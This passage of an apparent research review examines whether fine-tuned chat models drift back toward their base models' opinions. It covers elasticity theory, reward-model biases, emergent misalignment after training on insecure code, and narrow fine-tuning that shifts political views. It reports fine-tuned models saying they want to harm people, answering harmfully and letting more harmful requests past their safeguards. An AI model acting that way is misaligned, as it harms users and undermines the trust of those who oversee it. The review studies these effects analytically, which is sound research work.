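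Tam cautions in a footnote that the classifier learned its direction from the chat model, so the base model's scores do not necessarily measure partisanship. Checking this would require training a second classifier on the base model's activations. One prompt, "The Heritage Foundation promotes", also inflates the base model's spread. It scored 1.253, and without it the standard deviation would fall from 0.235 to about 0.20, still nearly three times the chat model's.

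A second experiment provides better evidence that the base model has partisan structure. Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into separate features, and found five features that responded to recognizable political content. These features were active on a few of the 84 prompts in the base model and on none in the chat model. Tam then pushed the activations of both models along some of these features. Pushing toward anti-Biden rhetoric made the base model call federal diversity programs "a joke", but the chat model kept describing what the programs were designed to do.

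Tam describes this as cutting the causal link between the partisan structure and the text, but "weakening" would be more accurate. In the earlier work, a push along the whole partisan direction reversed the chat model's stances, so the link still works when the push is strong enough or in the right direction.

Tam studied one model and did not fine-tune it further, so the results suggest that a return is possible, but not that ordinary fine-tuning causes one. Later training could also use the surviving direction to push the model toward either party, regardless of its base model's political leaning.

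### Reward models keep some of their base model's values

Traces of pretraining also remain in the reward models that score responses for PPO. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further on preference pairs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading open reward models, each built on Llama or Gemma. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as a response to questions that asked for a one-word answer, such as what the greatest thing ever is.

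Across 54 such prompts, the Llama reward models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma reward models to words about relationships, such as "love". The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The pretrained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

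Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the chat versions of both families, using the same data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the families narrowed only during the first third of training. When they varied the number of pairs from a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 to counter the difference between the families. Even that many did not close the gap between either family and reward models built on Qwen.

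A chat model trained with PPO could therefore pick up some values from its reward model's base model, in addition to those left over from its own. If the two base models come from the same family, preference optimization may partly preserve the values it is supposed to replace. Christian and colleagues did not test this by training chat models with these reward models. A reward model's preference for "freedom" over "love" is also weak evidence about what position a chat model would take on immigration.

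### Elasticity

Ji and colleagues offer a theory of why a model might return to its pretraining distribution, based on the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. If a model gives the next token a probability of *p*, an ideal code stores it in −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. A lower training loss therefore means a smaller compressed file.

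Ji and colleagues represent the possible responses in a dataset as a tree that branches at every token. A model of limited size can store only the upper levels. When it has to compress several datasets together, the weight of each branch is an average in which bigger datasets count for more:

*p* = Σ *pᵢ* |*Dᵢ*| / Σ |*Dᵢ*|,

where |*Dᵢ*| is the size of dataset *i* and *pᵢ* is the branch's probability in it. Pretraining data outweigh post-training data enormously, so they dominate the average.

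The main theorem describes what happens when someone adds a third, much smaller dataset, such as a company's fine-tuning data. The model then compresses both earlier datasets less well, but the loss is far greater for the smaller one. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the stiffer one stretches less. In their version, the size of the dataset plays the part of stiffness:

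|*D*₁| · ΔKL₁ ∝ |*D*₂| · ΔKL₂,

where ΔKL is the change in the KL divergence between the model's distribution and that dataset's. Suppose pretraining used 5 trillion tokens and post-training used 5 billion, a ratio of 1,000. If fine-tuning raises the model's divergence from the pretraining data by 0.001, it should raise the divergence from the post-training data by something like 1.

Under the "elasticity" theorem, further fine-tuning moves a model away from both its pretraining and post-training data, but much faster from the post-training data. That would explain why a chat model forgets its post-training, but not why it would end up closer to its base model, which the name suggests it would.

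The theorem also treats the model as if it had learned from all the data at once. Real chat models learn from one dataset after another, and the most recent data influence them more than their size would suggest. If size decided everything, a few billion tokens of post-training would hardly have changed the base model. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof depends on an assumption about how probability is spread over the responses. The case for a return therefore depends on their experiments, and they acknowledge that they lacked the resources to test elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment.

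### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues first tested whether it is easier to move a model back toward an earlier checkpoint than forward to a later one. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets, saving a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, although the difference was sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. They call this resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original distribution.

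A simpler explanation is that the later checkpoint has already trained on all the earlier checkpoint's data, while the earlier one has not trained on the data added since. Training on familiar material should be easier even if the model has no tendency to return to its pretraining distribution.

The second experiment tested rebound, the claim that a model with more post-training falls back faster. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples of one kind, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. In one version, the examples were positive and then negative film reviews, and a classifier counted how many of the model's reviews were positive. In the other, the examples were safe and then unsafe answers, and a separate model scored the safety of the responses.

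The models that had seen more positive or safe examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep early drop to the pull of the pretraining distribution, and the later slowing to the models having nearly returned to it. The drop was also steeper in larger Qwen models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and in TinyLlama checkpoints that had seen more pretraining data, across a range of 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

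A model with a higher score has more room to drop, which could explain the faster drop but not the lower final score. Training on 10,000 examples may also have taught the model the task format so well that it could learn the opposite content from very few examples. Both phases used the same kinds of prompts, so the experiment can't separate this effect from a pull toward pretraining.

The main limitation for measuring reversion is that the second dataset opposed the first. Training on negative reviews makes a model more negative whether or not its base model was negative. Ji and colleagues scored sentiment and safety, not opinions, and the scores do not show how close the final models were to their base models. An equivalent test for opinions would be to fine-tune a chat model on data that express no opinions, then check whether its answers to survey questions moved toward the base model's.

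### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, come closer to that test. They fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions and responses, and measured the fine-tuned models' KL divergence from both the base model's and the chat model's distributions. They chose the examples by the size of their gradients, which measures how strongly each would change the model's weights. The last column of the table gives the share of harmful requests that got past the model's safeguards, which was 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama before fine-tuning.

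| Model | Gradients of the examples | Divergence from base | Divergence from chat | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Largest | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| | Random sample | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| | Middling | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Largest | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| | Random sample | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| | Middling | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

In both models, fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients left the model closest to its base model and did the most damage to safety. Even a random sample of harmless examples raised the success rate of harmful requests in Qwen from 2.1% to 12.7%. Bach and colleagues interpret this as elastic reversion, and these results are the best evidence for it. However, the table omits the divergence between each chat model and its base model before fine-tuning, so readers can't calculate a reversion share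 from it.

The format of the answers may also explain part of the movement. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with the largest gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, such as classification, on which a chat model would normally write much more. Training on them teaches the model to be brief. A base model has not been trained to write long, helpful explanations, so a chat model that becomes terse could move closer to it without becoming like it in any other way.

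Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients pointed from the chat model's weights toward the base model's. In the final layer, the largest gradients pointed that way slightly more than medium-sized ones, with a similarity of 0.119 against 0.104 in one part of Qwen. There was no difference in the middle layers. They call this preliminary support.

### Emergent misalignment as a return to the base model

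In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it said it wanted to harm people. They named this emergent misalignment. If such behavior comes from the base model, it would be a striking case of reversion, since the fine-tuning data contain no violent text.

Giordani argues for this explanation using three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the chat model and the chat model after training on insecure code. The evidence includes the violent reply described earlier and a comparison of the probabilities that the three versions gave to 400 examples from each of nine datasets. The table shows five of these datasets. The first three columns of numbers give the average log probability of a whole response, where a number closer to zero means the model gave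 the text a higher probability. The last column, calculated from Giordani's entropy figures, shows how much of the randomness lost in post-training came back.

| Text | Chat | Base | After insecure code | Lost entropy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | −123.9 | −95.3 | −81.9 | 31% |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | −77.5 | −43.1 | −33.9 | 25% |
| Insecure code | −105.4 | −49.7 | −18.3 | 29% |
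| Answers to harmful requests (Toxic) | −235.3 | −171.2 | −164.7 | 32% |
| Extremely offensive answers (Toxic QA) | −711.7 | −626.8 | −635.6 | 44% |

Harmful text became more likely after the insecure-code training, but so did advice on staying healthy and correct answers about watermelon seeds. Giordani notes that harmless and harmful datasets showed much the same pattern. The chat model gave low probabilities to nearly any text that it wouldn't have written itself, and further fine-tuning reduced this effect. The violent reply may therefore reflect a general rise in the probability of such text rather than a return of violent tendencies.

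The two measures in the table also give different estimates of how far the model moved back toward its base. On eight of the nine datasets, the insecure model overshot, giving the text a higher probability than the base model did, but it recovered only 25% to 44% of the lost entropy. A model that had returned to its base would match it on both measures.

Giordani averaged the difference between the chat and base models' activations at each layer to define an "alignment direction", then measured where the insecure model fell along it to see which of the two it resembled. The insecure model stayed close to the chat model in the early layers but drifted toward the base model from about layer 30 onward. The same thing happened on harmless text, which Giordani takes as a sign that alignment had eroded in general.

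But that direction contains everything post-training changed, including tone, format and length, so movement along it may have nothing to do with safety. Like the projection *t*, the method also misses movement perpendicular to that direction, so an insecure model could be halfway back along the line between the two models and still be far from both.

One of Giordani's controls counts against the idea that any added data will make a model return to its pretraining distribution. A second dataset contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for the flaws, for example to test a security scanner. Betley and colleagues had found that training on this version did not cause broad misalignment. Since only the requests differed, elasticity, which depends on the size of the datasets, does not explain the different result.

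### Comparing misaligned models with their base models

A direct test of Giordani's explanation is to ask the base model and the misaligned model the same questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, did this with two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, fine-tuned on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as finance and medicine. A judge model scored how harmless each answer was, from 0 to 100.

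For the Qwen coding model that Giordani also used, they published separate scores for eight questions in three formats (24 prompts). The averages in this table are calculated from those scores.

| | Base model | Chat model | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmlessness | 91.2 | 99.7 | 92.9 |
| Average gap to the base model, prompt by prompt | 0 | 8.5 | 9.4 |

The insecure model did not return toward its base model on individual prompts, although its average score moved most of the way back. It scored higher than the base model on 13 prompts and lower on 11, and these differences cancel out in the average. The reversion share is about −0.10, so the insecure model was slightly further from its base model than the chat model had been. If the model had fully returned, sampling error would account for a gap of only one or two points.

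The differences also depended on the prompt's format. The insecure model was less harmful than the base model on all eight questions when the prompt asked for an answer in JSON, a structured data format, but more harmful on all eight when the prompt used a fixed template. A general return to the base model wouldn't depend on the format in this way, although the base model received its questions in a different layout, which may have affected the comparison.

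The results for other models and datasets were similar but less clear. All seven misaligned models differed significantly from their base models on 320 questions about harm, as did three of five on 1,414 ordinary user questions and five of 16 on the 24 prompts. The misaligned and base models' scores had an average correlation of about 0.3, so the base model's score explained roughly 9% of the variation between questions. Even this weak correlation may arise because some questions invite harmful answers from any model. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking this with a base model from another family.

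### Refusals and models with nothing to erode

A chat model that has returned to its base model should also have stopped refusing harmful requests. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that GPT-4o still refused 98.1% of them after training on insecure code, compared with 99.0% for a version trained on secure code. But the insecure-code version was more willing to express harmful wishes, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA was 63.5%, compared with 83.0% for the secure-code version.

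In Bach and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data had nearly the opposite effect, making harmful requests more likely to succeed. Different kinds of fine-tuning seem to weaken different parts of post-training, so a single test can't establish that a model as a whole has returned to its pretraining distribution.

Training base models on insecure code also tests the erosion account, because base models have no post-training to lose. According to Zhang and colleagues, Betley and colleagues found in 2026 that emergent misalignment can also appear in a pretrained model. Schreiber and Goldstein found tentative evidence of the same effect. They trained DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base on both secure and insecure code, using two random seeds, and each model showed a significant effect with only one seed.

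For each matched pair, the table shows how much lower the insecure version scored than the secure one on a ten-point alignment scale.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-30B, base | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B, chat | 0.29 | 0.24 |

In DeepSeek, the effect in the base model was about half as large as in the chat model. Taken at face value, about half of the harm would have happened without post-training to erode, and erosion might account for the rest. In Qwen, the base model was affected more than the chat model, which erosion can't explain. These are only two pairs of base and chat models, and the results vary a lot between seeds. Recent base models have also seen assistant-style text during pretraining, so they may have some alignment to lose.

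### How common the effect is, and when it appears

Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models, from 4 billion to 671 billion weights. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, and a judge scored the completions. Because any fine-tuning might lower the score a little, they counted a model as misaligned only if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure one. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest models, met this standard with both seeds.

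They also found that models with better initial alignment fell further after training on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60. In the main text they describe this as consistent with erosion, but in an appendix they subtract the effect of secure code, and the correlation shrinks to −0.15 and is no longer significant. Well-aligned models may therefore lose more from fine-tuning of any kind. The original correlation is also partly built in, because the fall is measured from the starting score and a model that starts near the bottom can't fall far.

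The timing doesn't match elasticity well either. Ji and colleagues saw the steepest drop after the first few hundred examples. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment from insecure code usually appeared late, after the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. It appeared much earlier with reckless medical advice, which overlaps with the questions about harm. How soon behavior changes therefore seems to depend on how closely the training data resemble the test, and Ji and colleagues' data resembled it as closely as possible.

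Similar problems affect experiments that reverse misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and the second round of risky training had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

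Rao and colleagues also tracked changes in the weights during training. The weights suddenly changed direction in the first phase but not in the later ones. Earlier work had linked such turns to the start of misalignment, but here they did not consistently coincide with harmful behavior. The study measured turns in the path of training, not closeness to the base model, so it does not directly contradict Giordani's layer results. However, it does show that an internal change is not enough to establish that behavior has changed, so researchers need to measure both.

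### What carries over to opinions

A base model is usually less safe than its chat model, so almost any loss of safety looks like a return to the base model. Opinions have no such predictable direction, because a base model may lean further left than its chat model, further right, or hardly at all. Narrow fine-tuning can also shift a model's ideology to a position that neither the base model nor the chat model held. A change in a chat model's opinions is therefore not evidence of reversion until someone has measured the base model's opinions.

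The closest results for opinions are the partial returns described earlier, which occurred during ordinary post-training in the neutral answers of Bhatia and colleagues' models and in the variety of Olmo 3's answers. The new training data alone could explain both, without any pull toward the pretraining distribution.

A direct test would start from a chat model whose base model is public and fine-tune separate copies on secure code and on insecure code, with answers of equal length. The explanations in this section imply different results when these copies answer survey questions.

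| Explanation | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Any new data lets the model spring back | Toward the base model | Toward the base model |
| Only data that conflict with post-training erode it | Little change | Toward the base model |
| The model learns something new | Little change | Away from the line between chat and base |

The projection *t* and the sideways remainder *s* can distinguish the last two rows, and comparison with the uniform baseline would show whether the answers had only become more random. Researchers should also test the same checkpoints on a set of harmful requests, because safety and opinions may not change together. The three Qwen models that Giordani compared would be an easy place to start, since reading the letter probabilities for a few hundred survey questions requires no new training.

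## Fine-tuning that moves opinions somewhere else

A chat model's opinions can change a great deal without moving back toward its base model. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 50 to 200 answers about one subject, such as economics or music, shifted its opinions on subjects the training never mentioned. The model moved left or right to match the leaning of the answers. The left-leaning and right-leaning copies started from the same chat model, whose base model has a single position on the left-right scale, so at least one of them was not moving back toward it.

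### Slanted answers on a single subject

For the main datasets, a Claude model wrote a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 technical economics questions. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer favors taxing consumption because taxes on capital discourage investment. The left-leaning answer favors taxing capital because the rich own so much of it, and the balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness. Graham and colleagues told Claude not to mention parties, politicians or culture-war topics, and every dataset passed OpenAI's moderation check. The copy trained on balanced answers serves as a control, because its training differed from that of the other two only in the slant of the answers.

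They call the range of unrelated topics on which opinions shift the breadth of generalization. A GPT-4.1 judge scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the shift on prompt *p* is

Δ(*p*) = *s*(*p*, fine-tuned) − *s*(*p*, original),

where *s* is the average score over repeated answers. A topic counts toward breadth if its average shift differs significantly from zero. The table gives the average over ten topics, including criminal justice, education and history before 1900. The music figures are calculated from the scores for each topic.

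| Training data | Right-leaning | Balanced | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, academic tone | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Economics, chatty assistant tone | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.16 |
| Practical business questions | −0.13 | −0.01 | +0.15 |
| Musical taste | −0.22 | none | +0.15 |
| Text from think tanks' websites | −0.07 | none | +0.11 |

In the first three rows, the right- and left-leaning copies shifted significantly on all ten topics. After the academic economics training, answers about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, moved by at most 0.05. Training on fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a diversity-minded HR consultant, produced a shift about 90% as large as the one from left-leaning economics training.

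Training on musical taste had about as large an effect as training on economics. Each music dataset has 100 short answers expressing a preference for either country music or pop, indie and hip-hop. Graham and colleagues also gave the models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German quiz that matches voters with parties. The original GPT-4.1 agreed most with the Greens. The country-music training raised its agreement with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament, from 24% to 89%. But these training answers express values as well as tastes. One recommends classic songs for children partly because they have "lyrics that aren't filthy".

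The food-safety datasets used a different scale, from scientific to credulous. One contained accurate advice in the voice of a wellness magazine. Training on it moved answers toward credulity by 0.48 on health and 0.41 on the weather. Answers about hobbies also moved, by 0.27, so much of this shift may be a general change of style.

The political results don't depend on the judge. In 159 forced choices between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option, the original model picked the left-leaning one 70% of the time, compared with 59% for the balanced economics copy, 42% for the right-leaning copy and 86% for the left-leaning copy. These results average over both orders of the options. When the researchers reversed the order, the right-leaning copy changed its usual choice on 40% of the items, and the original model did so on 18%. If the right-leaning option had always come first, the rightward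 shift would have looked about 40% larger.

The replication on Google's open Gemma-3-12B is less convincing. Left-leaning economics moved that model by +0.09 and right-leaning economics by −0.04, but balanced economics moved it by −0.06. Since the balanced answers moved the model further right than the right-leaning answers did, the right-leaning slant can't explain the rightward shift. In forced choices, the right-leaning copy moved further than the balanced one, but Graham and colleagues describe reversing the options only for GPT-4.1.

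### The same examples in a prompt

Graham and colleagues also put five training examples in the original model's prompt and measured the shift without any training. They call the extra shift from fine-tuning "amplification".

| | Fine-tuning | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning, new economics questions | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| Right-leaning, ten unrelated topics | −0.20 | −0.01 |
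| Left-leaning, new economics questions | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Left-leaning, ten unrelated topics | +0.20 | +0.15 |

They conclude that prompting indicates the direction of a shift and fine-tuning makes it larger. This fits the results for left-leaning examples, where prompting produced about three-quarters as much shift on unrelated topics as fine-tuning did. But prompting with right-leaning examples hardly changed the average, and it moved answers about criminal justice to the left. The comparison also confounds the method with the amount of data, since the prompt had five examples and the training set had 200. A prompt with all 200, roughly 30,000 words, would separate the two effects.

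### A new identity or lost safety training

Researchers usually explain the loss of safety after harmless fine-tuning as forgetting. Graham and colleagues argue that their effect is different in kind, because the model infers from the training answers what sort of person would give them, then answers as that person on other subjects.

The best evidence against forgetting as the explanation is that the direction of the shift depends on the slant of the training answers. Forgetting should have similar effects whether those answers lean left or right. The left- and right-leaning economics copies also became slightly better at challenging users who described dangerous delusions, with both scores rising from 0.74 to 0.82. On a math test, every fine-tuned model stayed within a percentage point of the original except the one trained on deliberately false food advice.

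The evidence from extreme answers is more mixed. On 85 prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing views, average extremity rose from 0.14 in the original model to 0.40 in the right-leaning economics copy. It also rose to 0.29 in the balanced copy, so training without a slant produced more than half of that increase. A general loss of safety training wouldn't explain the left-leaning copy's score of 0.12, so that loss and the slant of the training data may both affect the answers.

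Some of the shift may come from associations between words rather than from an identity. Right-leaning training raised the share of "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" choices in questions about physical directions from 47% to about 54%. Conservatives have no political reason to prefer these directions, so word association is a better explanation for this result. Graham and colleagues say the cause of the wider effect remains unknown.

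### How an identity can come from human text and match no real group

An identity acquired through fine-tuning can still come from the characters the model learned in pretraining. According to Marks and colleagues, training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the kind of character who would give that answer. For instance, training a model to use outdated bird names can make it answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century.

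People's musical tastes are also linked to their politics. *Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?* (DellaPosta, Shi and Macy, 2015) examined 22,572 correlations in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Conservatives were more likely to enjoy country and gospel, and liberals to enjoy jazz, blues and reggae. Traits such as age, education and class left much of this link unexplained. In the paper's simulations, similar people talked to and influenced one another more, which was enough to link tastes and opinions that had no logical connection. A model trained on what such people write could learn the same links.

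Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, found neurons that may help explain why fine-tuning a model on one political topic shifts its opinions on others. They fine-tuned four small models to lean left or right on one topic at a time, then looked for neurons whose activity differed between the two versions. About 4% of the neurons they examined differed on all six topics. Copying these neurons' activity from a right-leaning version into the original model moved its answers to the right on every topic. But freezing them during fine-tuning reduced the spillover to other topics by only about 20%, so most of it must have another cause.

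Such an identity can be a caricature. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) prompted three models to answer US surveys as particular people. The simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. The simulated partisans nearly followed a party line on every issue, which most people don't do. A model that acquires its identity through fine-tuning instead of a prompt may behave differently.

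Fine-tuning that gives a model exaggerated partisan views can move it closer to one group and further from the average of all adults. Suppose 75% of Republicans and 45% of all adults support a policy, and fine-tuning raises a model's support from 40% to 100%. Its gap with Republicans shrinks from 35 points to 25, while its gap with all adults grows from 5 points to 55.

Graham and colleagues found something similar on OpinionQA. The first row gives the original model's alignment scores, where 1 is a perfect match, and the other rows give changes from those scores.

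| | Democrats | Republicans | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.709 | 0.662 | 0.688 |
| Balanced economics | +0.015 | +0.028 | +0.020 |
| Right-leaning economics | +0.001 | +0.041 | +0.020 |
| Left-leaning economics | −0.008 | −0.034 | −0.019 |
| Country music | −0.090 | +0.015 | −0.044 |
| Pop, indie and hip-hop | −0.013 | −0.042 | −0.025 |

The country-music copy moved toward Republicans and away from the public. Both left-leaning copies moved away from every group, including Democrats. They looked more partisan only because they moved away from Republicans faster than from Democrats.

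The right-leaning economics copy moved closer to the public, but the balanced control moved just as close, so the slant doesn't seem to explain the change. Compared with the balanced copy, the right-leaning one was 0.013 closer to Republicans and 0.014 further from Democrats. These differences are small and have no confidence intervals. The balanced copy moved closer to every group, which may have happened because its answer distributions flattened. Entropy figures would help to check this. Graham and colleagues also don't mention changing the order of the options on this test, although right-leaning training strengthened the preference for the first option.

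### Training on favorite sports teams

Opinions can also shift without moving toward any recognizable group. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name 98 teams from coastal US states as its favorites, and another to name 99 teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative.

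Each model then rated its support for nine items, such as abortion and gay marriage, from 0 to 9. The original chat model put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of them. Both new copies spread their probability more widely, and their answers were similar on most questions. Both became more supportive of gun rights, a conservative position, and of abortion, a liberal one. On Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the original answered 5, while both copies often answered 0.

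Terry suggests that the copies may have learned to state opinions, which the original model usually denies having. Every training example asked about a preference and gave a definite answer. The other possibility is that the training made the model less coherent. When Terry asked the copies to explain unusual ratings, they sometimes defended the ratings but also contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense. After rating gay marriage 1 out of 9, the Southern copy sometimes said it should have answered 9.

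A control copy trained to name favorite colors could help separate these explanations. If it gave similar political answers, learning to state preferences would be enough to explain the shift. A second control, trained on equally short factual answers, would show how much of the shift came from fine-tuning in general. Terry compared the existing copies only with the original chat model, so the results don't show whether their wider range of answers resembles the pretrained model's.

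The training data may explain the contrast with the music results. A team's name reveals little about a fan's politics, while the music answers often include reasons.

### More extreme and less stable answers after insecure code

Fine-tuning can also push answers to the ends of a scale. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four large models on insecure code, and separate copies on secure code as a control. Each model played 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide. As each character, it rated 30 moral statements and questions from 0 to 5, ten times each.

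Fine-tuning on insecure code made extreme ratings more common in all four models. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%. Random answers would give a share of only 33%, so a flatter distribution of answers doesn't explain the rise. But fine-tuning on secure code also raised the share, to 48%, so more than half of the increase doesn't require insecure code.

Repeated answers also became less consistent. Stability, which Costa and Vicente measure as the inverse of the average standard deviation across repetitions, fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. Answers that varied usually stayed within one point of each other after secure code, while after insecure code they more often differed by two points or more.

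Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse, meaning that the model becomes less able to keep characters distinct and consistent. They argue that it is more than a switch to a villainous character. The original models rated caring and fairness low when they played villains, but most of the models trained on insecure code rated both high, along with nearly everything else. None of the four models did detectably worse on a general knowledge test. The study did not include pretrained models, so it can't show whether any of the change was reversion.

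### How to tell the patterns apart

The following procedure combines the distances described earlier with a neutral control, like Kaplan's model trained only on correct advice.

1. Fine-tune three copies of the chat model on the same questions, with answers of equal length: one copy on the slanted answers, one on answers with the opposite slant and one on neutral answers. Repeat each run with several seeds.
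2. Measure each copy's distance to the base model, to the whole population and to a list of demographic groups fixed in advance.
3. Subtract the neutral copy's distance from the slanted copy's. The original chat model cancels out, so the result is the effect of the slant.
4. Report the distances before the subtraction too. If any new training data make a model revert, the neutral copy will revert as well, and the subtraction will hide it.

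The economics results show that training on balanced answers can itself have effects. Training a second neutral copy on the chat model's own answers to the same questions would help reveal them.

The table shows what to expect from each kind of change. In practice, a model may show a mixture.

| Measurement | Return to the base model | New identity | Plain noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the base model | Shrinks, even where the base model has a clear lean | Shrinks on some topics and grows on others | Shrinks mainly where the base model's answers are evenly spread |
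| Projection *t* and sideways remainder *s* | *t* rises toward 1 and *s* stays small | *s* is large | Movement points toward equal odds |
| Gap to the population | Shrinks only if the base model is closer to people than the chat model is | Often grows | Shrinks where people are divided |
| Gaps to groups | Approach the base model's own gaps | Shrink for one group and grow for its rivals, or grow for all if the model overshoots | Shrink for most groups, especially evenly divided ones |
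| Entropy | Approaches the base model's | Can rise or fall | Rises toward equal odds |
| Lean across wordings | As consistent as the base model's | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Neutral copy | May move the same way | Moves little | Moves the same way |
| Copy with the opposite slant | Moves the same way | Moves the opposite way | Moves the same way |

The GPT-4.1 economics results fit the new-identity column best, because the left- and right-leaning copies moved in opposite directions and the balanced copy moved much less. Terry's two copies moved together, which fits noise better than regional identities. Learning to state opinions could also explain why they moved together. The insecure-code results don't fit any column neatly, because the answers became less stable but also more extreme.

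Outsiders can't complete the first two rows for GPT-4.1 because its base model is private. But Gemma-3-12B's base model is public, and Graham and colleagues have released their training data. Their 16 Gemma fine-tunes took about 1.3 hours in total on one GPU, so repeating them and adding the missing distances would take very little compute.

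## Deciding whether reversion means worse alignment

Even after a researcher has ruled out noise, flattening and a new identity, a return toward the base model may be good or bad depending on the model's purpose. A polling firm that tests questionnaires on a model wants its answers to vary as people's do, but a company that wants its public chatbot to stay out of politics does not. To judge a return, a researcher needs to know how the model was supposed to handle disagreement and must test its safety separately.

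### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues first separate two kinds of answer. A correct answer is one that someone can conclusively verify, or that an overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would accept. A reasonable answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or the support of a significant part of the population. When a question has several reasonable answers, a model can represent them in three ways:

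- **Overton pluralism:** the model's response presents every reasonable answer to the question.
- **Steerable pluralism:** when told to take a particular perspective, such as a political party's or a school of philosophy's, the model gives a response that faithfully reflects it.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a named population does, so that *P*(answer | model) = *P*(answer | population).

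*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* illustrates the difference with an invented question about whether a city should have more car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want many more, 30% want more but with exemptions, and 20% want no change. An Overton-pluralistic model describes all three positions in every answer. A distributionally pluralistic model argues for the first position in 50% of conversations, the second in 30% and the third in 20%. A steerable model can explain what matters to residents with limited mobility when a user asks for that perspective.

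A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared book reviews by people and by models. It grouped the reviews' sentences by meaning, then checked how many groups the models' reviews covered and in what proportions. Some models covered nearly the full range of points that people made, but made the rarer points too seldom.

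A model can also match a whole population while misjudging the groups within it. In another example from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large second group prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the population figure of 50%, but is 60 points off for each group.

The distances used to measure reversion are most relevant to distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for simulating a population, but they doubt that it suits every model. They ask whose opinions a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match, and note that random variation is undesirable when a model's behavior must be tightly controlled.

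### The neutrality that developers aim for

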